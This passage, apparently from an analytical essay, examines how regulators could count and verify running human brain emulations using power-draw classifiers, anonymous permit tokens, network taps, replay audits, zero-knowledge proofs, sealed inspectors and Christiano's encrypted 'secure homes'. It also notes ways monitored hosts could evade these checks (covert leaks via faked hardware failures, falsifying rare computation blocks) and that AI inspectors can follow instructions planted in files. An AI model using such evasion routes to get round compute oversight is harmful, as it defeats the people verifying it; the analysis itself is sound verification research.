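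Kimpson, Baker and Graham also tested five control loads that were not training, including a repeating non-AI program, the oscillation of a power controller and inference requests arriving at regular intervals. Three classifiers that could perfectly separate training from ordinary inference classified all five as training in at least 97 percent of traces. Programs whose power use varies in the same pattern over time produce the same meter readings. The results for real buildings could be better or worse, because the power readings came from a model and the researchers had to invent the part that represents inference.

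*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tests a method that would suit licensed emulation hosts better. It checks whether a chip's current matches recordings of the work the operator has declared, rather than looking for signs of training. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 and fitted a detector only to declared inference and idle time. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training, disguised or not.

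The detector raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time, which makes the result less impressive. An alarm indicates only that the work is undeclared. When the chip ran non-AI programs, the detector was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time.

The method depends on good reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the detector raised an almost continuous alarm whenever the chip was idle, which a verifier would at least notice. If the recordings accidentally or deliberately include forbidden work, the detector can miss that work without any sign of a problem. A verifier would therefore have to supervise the recording and periodically test the detector with work it should flag.

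### What an emulation might look like

Nobody has tested a classifier on a human emulation, since none exists, and the 25 non-AI workloads that Gargiulo and Kulp list don't include a brain simulation. The last column of this table is therefore a guess based on how today's brain simulations use their hardware.

| Signal | AI training | AI inference | Human emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Heavy | Heavy when reading a prompt, lighter when writing | Light compared with memory traffic |
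| Memory | Large, with a burst of rewriting at each update | Large, mostly reading | Very large, with scattered reading and small changes as the person learns |
| Traffic between chips | Heavy and regular | Depends on the model and its users | Frequent small messages carrying spikes |
| Rhythm of power use | About once a second | Usually irregular | Follows the program's time steps and the activity of the brain |

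Memory use is probably the most useful signal. Even at the low estimate, an emulation would fill the fast memory of 625 H100s. Golosio and colleagues estimate that a patch of cortex smaller than a square millimetre can produce a billion synaptic events per second, which would also keep the links to that memory busy. It would be unusual for hundreds of chips to have full memory and busy memory links while doing little arithmetic.

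A verifier might detect some of this without trusting the chip's counters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) measures how long test computations and memory accesses take, which changes when other work competes for the chip. An emulation that left almost no memory free should affect such tests strongly, but they would show only that something large was running.

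AI inference could look similar to an emulation, because the speed at which a language model writes text also depends mainly on how fast the chip can read memory. A language model reads its weights in long, orderly runs, whereas an emulation's spikes require scattered reads. Counters that report total memory use once a second would probably not reveal this difference, though a faster probe might.

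The rhythm of an emulation's power use would depend on the emulation's speed. If the program exchanges spikes after every simulated millisecond, its power use might pulse 1,000 times a second at human speed. A building meter taking a few readings a second would miss these pulses. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe might pick them up, since most of the signal from AI work was below 20,000 cycles a second. At a thousandth of human speed, the same emulation would pulse once a second, as AI training does.

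A detector built to find AI training could also raise a false alarm every time an emulated person running at human speed slept. In deep sleep, large groups of neurons in the cortex alternate between firing and silence roughly once a second. An event-driven emulator does less work when neurons are silent, so its power use might rise and fall at the same rate.

Scientific simulations are also likely to be confused with emulations. Like an emulation, a weather model advances in fixed time steps and exchanges data between neighbouring chips after each one. Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot separate AI training from climate or molecular simulation, and there is little reason to expect emulations to be easier to distinguish. The closest match would be a research model of a generic human brain, like the 86-billion-neuron simulations that already exist. It could use the same program and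 hardware as an emulation. The legally important difference is that an emulation's connections come from a particular person, which a power meter cannot detect.

The signature would also vary with the hardware. *Constructive community race* (2025) compares the energy that different machines use to simulate the same small piece of cortex. A group of servers with ordinary processors used 9.9 millionths of a joule per synaptic event, about 95 times as much as a recent gaming graphics card. A classifier trained on emulations running on one kind of chip might fail on another, especially one with an unusual memory design. Researchers could start testing these guesses now by recording existing brain simulations alongside AI workloads.

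### How many alarms would be right

Even an accurate classifier can give mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 machines runs an illegal emulation. A classifier detects 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of all other machines. If *p* is the share of machines with an illegal emulation, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

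*p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

If 100 of a million machines ran illegal emulations, a classifier that detected 95 of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other machines would raise 10,094 alarms. Only about 0.9 percent of those alarms would be correct. If each alarm took an inspector one working day to resolve, the regulator would need about 46 inspectors working for a year to resolve them all.

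At Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate of 3.06 percent, only about 0.3 percent of alarms would be correct. For roughly half to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.01 percent. None of the 2026 experiments tested enough varied, realistic workloads to demonstrate a rate that low. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator.

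The example also assumes one decision per machine, but a monitor that judges every 30-second window would make 2,880 decisions a day. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, that would produce about 29 false alarms per machine per day. Kimpson reduces false alarms by requiring three of five consecutive windows to look wrong. But one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would still mean about 27,000 a day at a site with 10,000 chips, unless the monitor combined readings from chips working on the same program.

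Repeating the test helps if its errors are random. If a second, independent test had the same error rates and the regulator acted only when both gave an alarm, it would be right about 47 percent of the time it acted. But many errors would not be random. For example, a laboratory that runs brain simulations every day would probably set off a false alarm on both tests.

A classifier would be more useful after other evidence had narrowed the search. If customer records or a tip pointed to a group of machines of which 1 in 100 ran an illegal emulation, about 49 percent of the same classifier's alarms would be right. The need for other evidence is also a reason to use the classifier mainly at registered sites, where the verifier can ask what a machine is doing and check the answer. A hidden site has no verifier's meter on its power supply, so someone would first have to find it by other means.

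### One mind or two

A classifier that recognised emulations perfectly would still not count them. The power that a site draws while running emulations is roughly

*P* = *P*₀ + *N* × *s* × *a* × *e*

*P*₀ is the power the site uses regardless of what it is running, *N* is the number of copies, *s* their speed relative to a human, *a* the number of synaptic events per second in one mind at human speed, and *e* the energy per event. A meter measures only *P*. Two copies at human speed can draw the same power as one copy at double speed, or as one copy at human speed on hardware that uses twice as much energy per event.

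Schöfmann and colleagues were able to calculate *e* for their cortex simulation because they had the program's spike count as well as its power use. They measured power ten times a second, added it up to get the total energy, and divided by the number of synaptic events, which they estimated from the spike count. A verifier would need a similar count from inside the emulation and a reason to believe it.

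Power is a poor guide even to the total amount of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden work on Nvidia A100 chips could not be ruled out with a perfect power meter. In the worst case, the hidden work could reach 1.16 times the machine's full capacity for the declared kind of work. The figure can exceed one because chips process some number formats faster than others. The strictest additional checks, which include running the declared work again, reduced the figure to 0.059. At the same fraction, a site with 10,000 H100-class chips could hide up to 5.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, enough arithmetic for 590 copies at the low estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per copy. The real number would probably be lower, because an emulation's memory traffic uses extra energy.

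Memory is a better clue to the number of copies, because it depends little on their speed. If a site's fast memory has room for only one mind, the site is probably running no more than one. Larger sites are harder to judge, because the memory in use might hold a paused copy or another program. Two recent copies of the same person could also share the parts of their data that have not yet diverged.

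Comparing a site's power use with its past use might reveal a large increase in the number of copies, but probably not a single extra copy. Suppose a host has a licence for 50 copies, and each copy's power use varies independently by about 20 percent with the person's activity. Their total power use would typically vary by about 3 percent, while a 51st copy would add 2 percent. Averaging over several weeks would make the extra copy easier to notice, unless the emulations had also become busier or the host had updated its software.

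None of these signals shows whether a copy is allowed. A second copy of Ana runs the same program as the first on almost the same data. Whether it is legal depends on her consent, the host's licence and the number of copies elsewhere, none of which affects how much power it draws. The classifier would also produce the same result for an emulation working as a lawyer and one held prisoner.

More precise sensors might eventually distinguish one person's emulation from another's, but they could also expose private information, perhaps including some of what an emulation was thinking. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers recovered the structure and weights of AI models from physical signals, and others in which researchers reconstructed users' text from traces of a model's internal activity.

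## Counting copies without reading the minds

To enforce a copy cap, a verifier needs to know whether the number of running copies is within the limit. It does not need to know what the copies remember or think, and ideally it would not learn who they are. Power readings are too imprecise to count copies. A register that named each running copy would give the count, but it would also record where every emulated person was at every moment. Cryptographers have worked on similar problems since the 1980s, mostly for electronic money, and their methods could probably handle the counting, but it is much harder to show that a site runs nothing beyond the counted copies.

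### From digital cash to copy permits

A digital coin is a number with a bank's signature on it, so its owner can copy it and try to spend it twice. A bank could catch this by recording who spends each coin, but it would then know everyone's purchases. *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1988) proposed the first untraceable cash that worked offline and exposed double spenders. Finney explains in *Detecting Double Spending* that the customer stays anonymous if she spends each coin only once, but spending a coin again reveals her identity.

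A straight line shows how this is possible. Let *I* be the customer's account number and *s* a secret number belonging to one coin. When she spends the coin, the shop picks a random number *x*, and she replies with

*y* = *I* + *s* × *x*

The shop cannot work out *I* from one reply because it does not know *s*, but the bank can calculate both from two replies for the same coin. Suppose *I* is 731 and *s* is 12. A shop that picks 5 receives 791, and a shop that picks 20 receives 971. The bank divides the difference between the replies, 180, by the difference between the picks, 15, to get 12. It then subtracts 5 × 12 from 791 to get 731. Real systems use much larger numbers, and the customer also has to prove cryptographically that her reply is correct.

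*How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) adapts digital cash to enforce limits that apply per period. One example is an online game whose owner wants to stop a million people from playing on one licence, without tracking players. Each user receives a dispenser that can produce up to *n* single-use tokens in each period. The dispenser refreshes automatically, so the user deals with the issuer only once. Nobody can link an honest user's tokens to one another or to the day she obtained the dispenser.

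The following scheme applies known cryptography, but nobody seems to have published a version for emulations. Suppose the law allows three running copies of Ana, the emulated lawyer from the earlier example.

1. Ana proves her identity to a permit office, which gives her a dispenser that produces three tokens every ten minutes.
2. At the start of each period, every running copy of Ana presents one token to the chips it runs on.
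3. The chips check that the token comes from a valid dispenser, then send its serial number, their random number and the reply to a central register.
4. If an emulation has no fresh token, the chips save its state and pause it.
5. If the same serial number reaches the register twice in one period, the office calculates whose dispenser it came from.

| Period | Serial numbers that Ana's dispenser can produce | Serial numbers that reach the register |
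|---|---|---|
| 10:00 to 10:10 | 4417, 9032, 2788 | 4417, 9032, 2788 |
| 10:10 to 10:20 | 6150, 1893, 7724 | 6150, 1893, 7724, 1893 |

In the first period, the register receives three valid tokens, perhaps among thousands of others, and the office cannot tell that they belong to the same person. At 10:10 Ana's host starts a fourth copy, which has to reuse a token. If the two replies for 1893 match those in the cash example, the office gets Ana's account number, 731.

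To cap the total number of copies across all minds, the office could issue one single-token dispenser for each permitted copy. The number of different serial numbers in a period would then equal the number of lawful copies running, and the office could publish that total. If the law also limited speed, it could require ten tokens for a copy running at ten times human speed.

The cryptography takes negligible computation compared with running a brain emulation. Each copy would present 144 tokens a day, and presenting one takes 35 exponentiations, the basic operation in this kind of cryptography. Camenisch and colleagues' method needs only 13 when the limit is one token per period. An earlier method needed more than 1,400 to reduce the chance of cheating to one in a million, but even that is negligible by comparison.

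Competing hosts could also add up their copies without revealing their own counts. Three hosts running 40, 35 and 20 copies would each split their count into three random parts, keep one part and send one to each of the others. Each host would then publish the sum of the parts it holds, and the three sums would add up to 95. *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (Garfinkel, 2021) describes an Estonian system that used related methods to look for tax fraud in companies' confidential sales records, though Estonia never adopted it. Adding up counts this way is simpler than using tokens, but it relies on every host entering its true count.

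### Accidents, theft and borrowed permits

A copy that restarts from a backup after a power failure might not remember using its token and could present it again. Camenisch and colleagues considered a similar case where a sensor resets and sends the same report twice. Their solution lets the verifier detect every reuse but keeps the user anonymous until she exceeds a set number of glitches. If the law allowed five glitches a year, a cheating host could use them to run an extra copy for 50 minutes a year without revealing anyone's identity. A hardware counter that recorded which tokens a mind had used would reduce the need for such an allowance.

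The scheme also identifies the owner of the dispenser, who may not be the person who cheated. The mathematics prevents outsiders from framing an honest user, but only while she controls the dispenser's secret. Ana's host may store that secret alongside her mind file. If the host secretly started a fourth copy, the evidence would point to Ana, and revoking her dispenser would pause her lawful copies too. The register would therefore need an encrypted record of which machines accepted each token, one that the office could open only after a token was reused.

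Permits might help reveal theft. Suppose Ana's permit allows three copies. If she runs all three and a thief uses her stolen dispenser to start another on monitored chips, a serial number will appear twice. But if she normally runs only one, the thief can use her two spare tokens without creating a duplicate. She could prevent this by asking for a limit of one or by using all three tokens herself.

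Ben, who runs no copies, could also sell his tokens to Ana's host. The total number of copies would stay within the law, but Ana would exceed her personal limit. To stop this, the chips would have to check that a token belongs to the mind presenting it, using the kind of lineage record discussed under attestation. Anonymity also depends on how many emulated people there are. If there were only five, an official could often guess whose token had arrived.

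### Checking that nothing else is running

A count of permits includes only copies on chips that require them. It misses hidden farms, and the operator of a registered site might find a way to run an emulation without triggering the check. The verifier therefore also needs evidence that a registered site is not running undeclared work.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes MIRI's 2026 design for collecting such evidence, intended for AI agreements between rival states. Devices called network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of machines and calculate hashes of it. The verifier receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the data but cannot later change it without causing a mismatch. The verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed auditing room inside the operator's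 own building. Computers in the room repeat the declared computation from its recorded inputs and check that it gives the recorded outputs, and normally only the verdict leaves the room.

A companion paper from June 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, describes a gateway for a data centre's outside connections that doesn't require the operator and the verifier to trust each other's processors. A glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the gateway sends to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that only correct hashes leave. To stop the operator from hiding messages in the traffic, the gateway releases data on a fixed schedule and overwrites spare fields with random numbers that both sides help to generate. The gateway is still a design, though its main parts already exist in other products.

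As with chip inspections, random checks keep the cost down. If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Records checked | 1 percent of records are false | 0.1 percent of records are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 percent | 10 percent |
| 300 | 95 percent | 26 percent |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9 percent | 63 percent |
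| 3,200 | Practically certain | 96 percent |

The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the site. Suppose 1 percent of a host's outgoing documents are the work of a hidden copy, passed off as Ana's. Repeating the declared work behind 300 randomly chosen documents would expose the host with 95 percent probability, because the declared Ana, given her recorded inputs, would not have written the hidden copy's documents.

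Sampling cannot find a copy that leaves no record. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their gateway is meant to stop results from leaving and does not directly prevent hidden computation. This limitation matters less for AI training, because the result is a very large file. Cankaya thinks that defenders can realistically reduce leaks through radio signals and power lines to below kilobits per second, though not to zero. At one kilobit per second, a terabyte of model weights would take about 250 years to leak, while a 30-kilobyte legal opinion written by an emulation would take four minutes.

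Even slower leaks could be valuable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator of a 200,000-chip cluster could send out about one kilobit a day by choosing when to fake hardware failures. A hidden emulation could use that channel to tell an investment fund what to buy each morning. Someone who only wanted to mistreat a copy would not need to send anything out.

Surprise memory tests may therefore be more useful for emulations than watching the network. Cankaya's version fills a machine's free memory with random data, then requests random pieces of it under a strict deadline. Ordinary memory responds in about 100 billionths of a second and a very fast disk in several millionths, so the delay can show whether the data is in memory. If a site with 1,000 H100s has 80 terabytes of fast memory and its one declared mind needs 50, filling the other 30 with random data leaves no room for a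 second complete mind. However, a recent copy of the first might share much of its data and so need less room.

Filling the memory of a large group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours. The verifier would also have to rule out answers from a neighbouring machine. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing test over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

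### Replay creates another copy

Repeating a language model's calculation uses some electricity, but repeating Ana's also runs another copy of her. If three copies are already running, the replay is a fourth, so the law would need an exemption for auditors.

The moral objection is more serious. If two runs of a program contain twice as much experience as one, as Bostrom and Shulman believe, an auditor who replays ten seconds of Ana's life makes someone live through those ten seconds again, including any pain. Replaying a suspected case of torture to confirm it would repeat the torture. People who think an exact repetition adds no new experience will not share this objection.

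The design of the auditing room makes this worse. Neither side trusts the other's hardware, so Cankaya recommends repeating the work on at least three independent computers, belonging to the operator, the verifier and a third party. On three computers, three hundred checks of ten seconds each would create two and a half hours of additional experience. But ending the replays would not destroy any unique memories, because an exact replay finishes in a state that the original Ana has already passed through.

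The auditor could reduce the problem by replaying only fragments of a mind. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, AFTUNE, that does this for AI models. It divides the computation into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps. During training, the company records the data that passes between blocks and commits to it with hashes. An auditor can later recompute one block from its recorded starting point and compare the result with the record, without loading the whole model. In tests on two language models, the recording slowed training by 11 to 36 percent.

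For an emulation, a block could be one chip's share of the brain's computation over ten seconds. If Ana runs on 625 chips, 300 such blocks equal about five seconds of her whole mind's computation, or 15 seconds across three auditing computers. Bostrom and Shulman also hold that significant consciousness requires significant computation and complexity, so an isolated 625th of a brain would presumably experience little or nothing. Nobody knows how large a fragment would have to be to experience more than that.

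Blocks also let a host cheat by falsifying less of the emulation. A host could run Ana honestly and falsify only the chip that controls her typing, which would make false blocks much rarer. Random checks are poor at finding rare false blocks. In an example from Jin and colleagues, checking 10 of 1,000 blocks catches a cheat who has altered 100 of them about 65 percent of the time. They suggest choosing blocks to suit the likely attack, which here would mean more often checking the parts of the brain that produce speech and movement.

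Replay has practical difficulties too. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits. In an emulation, that change might decide whether a neuron fires, and two runs could then diverge. Jin and colleagues found that errors grew with the length of the recomputed block, which is another reason to keep blocks short. Cankaya argues that an AI company can make replay exact by recording its hardware, its software and how it groups requests, but nobody has tested this on an emulation. The stored starting points are also a security risk, because together they make up a mind file that a thief could run.

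### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let the host show that it ran a computation correctly without an auditor repeating it or seeing the data. The idea is fairly old, and *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them*, a review of the field, describes the early hope that a single reliable PC could monitor a herd of supercomputers. Permit tokens already use such proofs, which take little compute because they only have to show that a token came from a valid dispenser. For an emulation, the host would have to prove that one committed state of Ana's brain led to the next under an approved program, and the proof would have to cover an enormous amount of arithmetic.

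Estimates of the overhead of proving a computation vary widely. Jin and colleagues put it at thousands of times the original computation for AI models. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one graphics processor to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. In 2026 another researcher tested very small models and found that proving one output token took over a million times as long as producing it. These proofs reproduced the chip's exact arithmetic, and a version that used whole numbers was about ten times faster.

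The researcher first argued that even a millionfold overhead was feasible, because a site that devoted 0.1 percent of its computing power to proofs could prove one token in a billion. A contributor to Plan A replied that, according to experts, each proof would also have to cover all the earlier text the model had read, which could require another 10,000 times more computation. The researcher answered that the host could commit to the model's stored intermediate results and prove only the latest step. But a cheat could then hide about 30 kilobytes in each false step instead of one token, so the amount they could expect to smuggle out before getting caught rose from gigabytes to tens of terabytes.

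An emulation would probably face the same trade-off, because its state at each moment depends on everything before it. An H100 needs about 24 milliseconds just to read all its fast memory once, so it could not commit to its state by hashing all of that memory after every simulated millisecond. Suppose each chip makes a commitment every ten seconds, and the verifier asks for proofs of 300 ten-second blocks a day. This would keep about 100 chips busy with an overhead of 3,000, or about 35,000 chips with an overhead of a million. For a host running 100 minds on 62,500 chips, the first would be a minor expense, but the second would add more than half to its hardware.

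It is unclear whether making a proof also repeats the experience. If the host saved all the intermediate values, making the proof would mostly involve algebra on those values, which may not count as running the emulation. If the host had to run Ana again to recover them, the objection to replay would apply here too.

A proof also depends on rules written by programmers, who have sometimes left gaps that let false statements pass. Even a perfect proof covers only the computation it describes. Garfinkel warns that proving that something is absent, such as a banned material anywhere in a country, is much harder than proving that something exists. A host that had proved every computation of its licensed copies would still have to account for the rest of its hardware.

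### An inspector that forgets

An alternative is to let an inspector see everything but report almost nothing. Garfinkel compares this to a bomb-sniffing dog. A police officer who searches a bag sees all its contents, whereas the dog indicates only whether there are explosives. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital mind that has full access to a private computer, reports whether it found criminal activity and then discards its memories of the inspection. They cite Hanson's *The Age of Em* and writing by Shulman from 2010.

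The verifier would keep a saved inspector whose hash both sides had recorded. For each inspection, it would start a fresh copy of the inspector inside a sealed machine at the host's site. The inspector would examine the memory, compare the emulations it found with their permits and give one of a few fixed answers. The machine would then erase that copy of the inspector. Cankaya describes a similar protocol, Agentic Witnessing, in which a language model reads private files and can answer only true, false, unsure or error. With four possible answers, each inspection would reveal at most two bits, so daily inspections for ten years would reveal less than a kilobyte.

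Even a kilobyte of output could do harm if officials were free to choose the questions, because the answer to whether Ana supports the opposition takes only one bit. Both sides would have to agree on the question in advance and control other signals, such as how long the inspector takes or whether it reports an error.

They would also have to trust the inspector. Bostrom and Shulman propose publishing its source code so that everyone can check it. This might work for a simple program, but if the inspector were itself an emulation, its "code" would be trillions of connections that nobody can interpret. A matching hash would prove that it was the same inspector as last time, and thousands of trials on machines with known contents could show how reliable it was, but it might still fall for a trick that the trials did not include. Cankaya lists a related weakness in AI inspectors, which can follow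 instructions planted in the files they read.

Arms control offers some precedent. Inspectors have tested sealed devices that analyse the radiation from a nuclear warhead and reveal only whether it passes. But according to Cankaya, three decades of work have produced no electronic system that rival states both trust, except for extremely simple chips. A computer able to run a human-level inspector would be far more complex. Each side could use its own inspector and release a verdict only if they agreed, but then more than one party's software would be reading Ana's mind.

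An emulated inspector would also count as a running copy, and it would have to agree beforehand to being erased. Inspection software without experiences would avoid the issue.

Such software would probably be enough for counting, since it would only have to find active sessions and match them with permits, not understand what anyone was thinking. A more capable inspector could help recognise an emulation disguised as another program, or find out whether a copy had consented to its existence. But Garfinkel points out that private surveillance helps to enforce bad laws as effectively as good ones, and because the inspector would reveal nothing beyond what it was checking for, it would remove one of the usual objections to surveillance.

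## Copy protection built into the emulated mind

Permits and inspections work only on hardware that a verifier can reach. Protection built into the mind file would apply wherever the file goes. Christiano's design for "secure homes" does this by encrypting an emulation together with a virtual environment that the emulation controls. The hardware's owner could still switch the emulation off, but could not read its mind, change it or start an independent second copy.

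### An encrypted home

The design relies on program obfuscation, which turns a program into an equivalent one that people can run but not understand. Ideally, an obfuscated program would reveal nothing except its outputs. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) recounts that Barak and colleagues proved no method can achieve this for every program, so cryptographers settled for a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. Jain, Lin and Sahai's *Indistinguishability obfuscation* defines it for any two programs that have the same size and running time and give the same output for every input. Nobody with realistic computing power should be able to tell their obfuscated versions apart.

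A related tool, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate with encrypted data. A server that adds an encrypted 2 to an encrypted 3 gets an encrypted 5, which only the holder of the key can read. An obfuscated program can contain the key itself and so release selected results in readable form.

In Christiano's design, the obfuscated program is a controller that moves the emulation forward one step at a time. For Ana, the emulated lawyer, a step would go like this:

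1. The host supplies Ana's encrypted state and an input, such as a client's message.
2. The controller checks its own signature on the state, to make sure nobody has altered it, and decrypts it.
3. It computes the next moment of Ana's life.
4. It encrypts and signs her new state, then returns it to the host with anything she has chosen to send out.

Ana can furnish her home as she likes, decide how messages reach her and pause herself for as long as she wants. However, the host can save her encrypted state and run it more than once, so it could show the same Ana a billion different messages until one version of her gave in.

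Software alone cannot enforce copy protection. *One-Time Programs*, a 2022 post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, explains that a program restored from a backup behaves as if it were running for the first time. Something outside the program has to keep track of what has already happened.

### A single timeline

Christiano would use a small tamper-resistant device that contains a secret key and a counter. When the host submits an input, the device signs it together with the current counter value, then adds one to the counter. The emulation's encrypted state includes a step number, and the controller advances the emulation only if the signed counter value matches that number.

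Suppose that Ana and the device are both at 8, and the host makes a duplicate of her before sending anything.

| What the host does | Signature it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sends contract A to Ana | Contract A, 8 (new) | Ana advances to 9 |
| Sends contract B to the duplicate | Contract B, 9 (new) | The duplicate needs an 8, so it stalls |
| Sends contract B to Ana | Contract B, 9 (reused) | Ana advances to 10 |
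| Sends contract A to the duplicate | Contract A, 8 (reused) | The duplicate advances to 9, exactly repeating Ana's earlier step |

A restored backup stalls for the same reason as the duplicate. But old signatures remain valid, so the host can make either one repeat what Ana has already done. After a power failure, the host can use this to restore a backup and replay the signed inputs until Ana catches up. The repeats produce no new legal advice and so would not affect wages, but they raise the same moral objection as an auditor's replay.

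The system is also fragile. If the signature for step 10 were lost before the host saved it, Ana could never advance, because the device would not issue another signature for that step. Losing the device would have the same effect. Any recovery procedure would have to prevent a dishonest host from falsely claiming a loss.

To make a permitted copy, or fork, Ana needs the public key of a second device. The controller creates a copy tied to that device, and each Ana then follows her own counter. Ideally, the manufacturer signs each device's public key so that Ana can check the device is genuine. A trusted organisation could do the signing online instead, but every new input would then have to travel there and back.

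### Simpler devices and quantum secrets

Christiano also describes a version using devices that each hold two secrets and reveal either one on request, but never both. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum proposed such devices in 2008 and called them one-time memories. Each step of Ana's life would use up 100 of them. The host submits an input along with the serial numbers of the 100 devices for the following step, and the controller hashes these into 100 bits. Each bit determines which secret the host must obtain from one of the current step's devices.

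With four devices, one input might give the string 0110 and another 0011. To run Ana on both inputs, the host would need both secrets from each of the second and fourth devices, which is impossible if the devices work properly.

At one input a minute, Ana would use 144,000 one-time memories a day, although thousands could fit on one USB stick. As of 2022, nobody was known to have built the hardware, according to *One-Time Programs*. The post suggests imitating it with the lockboxes in phones and cloud services, which erase a stored key after too many wrong passcodes. The simplest scheme uses 80 shuffled lockboxes for each one-time memory, so Ana would need 8,000 for every step. The post describes ways to use far fewer, but the one that needs the fewest relies on cryptography that is not yet practical.

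A third version replaces the trusted device with a small quantum computer. The controller uses 100 hard-to-reverse functions, each of which gives the same output for two different inputs. For each function, the quantum computer holds a secret in the form of a superposition, or combination, of both inputs. Measuring it yields one input and destroys the other, and nobody can feasibly find both. To advance Ana, the controller has the quantum computer irreversibly change these secrets and prove that it has done so. A duplicate would need the old secrets, which no longer exist. To fork Ana, the quantum computer would expand the 100 secrets to 400, use up 200 in checks and divide the rest between the two copies.

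Christiano gives this approach at least 85 percent odds of working but says it needs new ideas and an expert's analysis. It would fail against an attacker whose quantum computer could run the entire home in superposition, which might take quadrillions of quantum bits. Continuing research on related tools includes *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, on quantum keys that can sign only once, and *How to Copy-Protect Malleable-Puncturable Cryptographic Functionalities Under Arbitrary Challenge Distributions* (2025), on quantum copy protection for a class of cryptographic functions, which are far simpler than a mind. In 2021 Garfinkel described quantum copy protection as particularly far from practical use.

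### The cost of encryption

In 2021 Christiano estimated that obfuscation would slow a program by a factor of around 10¹⁰. At that rate, an obfuscated Ana would take about 317 years to think for one second on hardware that could otherwise run her at human speed.

Most of the hoped-for reduction in computation comes from obfuscating only a small controller and using less demanding methods for the rest of the work. Homomorphic encryption might eventually slow a computation by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Alternatively, an untrusted computer could do the work and prove to the controller that the result was correct. Christiano could imagine this requiring closer to 2 times the original computation than 100 times. Such a proof would not keep Ana's thoughts secret, but hiding them might only double the computation again, because the method would not have to hide that the computer was simulating a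 brain.

Christiano would not be surprised by a total slowdown by a factor of 2, but also finds a factor of 10 or 10,000 plausible. The table applies these factors to the earlier estimate of $110,000 a year for a mind that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, ignoring memory limits.

| Slowdown | Cost of one mind per year |
|---|---|
| None | $110,000 |
| 2 | $220,000 |
| 10 | $1.1 million |
| 10,000 | $1.1 billion |
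| 10¹⁰ | $1.1 quadrillion |

Even a small slowdown would matter in a competitive labour market. If encryption doubled the $10,000 hardware cost in the earlier wage example, a protected emulation would have to earn $22,000 a year instead of $12,000, and unprotected ones would undercut it. With a cap that held wages at $60,000, a protected emulation could cover its costs even if encryption slowed it by a factor of almost six. Secure homes would therefore probably need legal support to become common, and Christiano expects that most digital people will never have one.

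### Progress since 2021

Obfuscation has improved a lot in theory. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) estimates that its method makes one formerly very slow step at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. Another step now takes up most of the computation, and the paper's latest revision, from June 2026, still describes this kind of obfuscation as far from practical.

According to *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter about the Ethereum Foundation team behind Diamond iO, obfuscating a circuit with four bits can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. If those four bits are its input, the circuit has only 16 possible inputs, and its outputs could be listed in a short table. Suegami (2025) acknowledges in *Diamond iO*, a set of conference slides, that the software at that time hid only a key, not the whole circuit, and that its security settings might be too optimistic.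 PSE's *Machina iO*, the team's roadmap for 2026, listed the project as 10 percent complete and scheduled its first obfuscation with at least 64 input bits for the third quarter.

The team's longer-term plan resembles Christiano's proposal for reducing computation. *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (Suegami and Bottazzi, 2025) proposes obfuscating one small general-purpose circuit and leaving most of the computation to homomorphic encryption and short proofs. The plan is intended for private contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, but one reusable circuit could also suit many emulations. The plan still lacks several components, including a practical way to prove that a homomorphic computation was correct.

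### Whether the cryptography would last

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The refutation raises the question of whether obfuscation is still secure.

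Diamond iO does not assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It relies partly on the difficulty of learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering secret numbers from equations whose answers are all slightly wrong. The security proof requires attacks on LWE to take at least sub-exponential time, which is a weaker requirement than exponential time. For example, an attack that took 2^(*n*/log₂ *n*) steps would grow more slowly than any exponential, but it would still take about 2^50,000 steps when *n* is a million. A sub-exponential assumption might require only 2^√*n*, or 2^1,000. An algorithm can therefore refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis without threatening the assumptions behind obfuscation.

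The new algorithms are also very slow in practice. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only for problems with more than 10^10,000 variables. Researchers have extended the results to the elliptic-curve problem behind many digital signatures, which Ana's counting device might use. 菅野 (Satoru Kanno), in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, worked through one of these papers in November 2026 and found no reason to lower the security estimate of P-256, a widely used curve.

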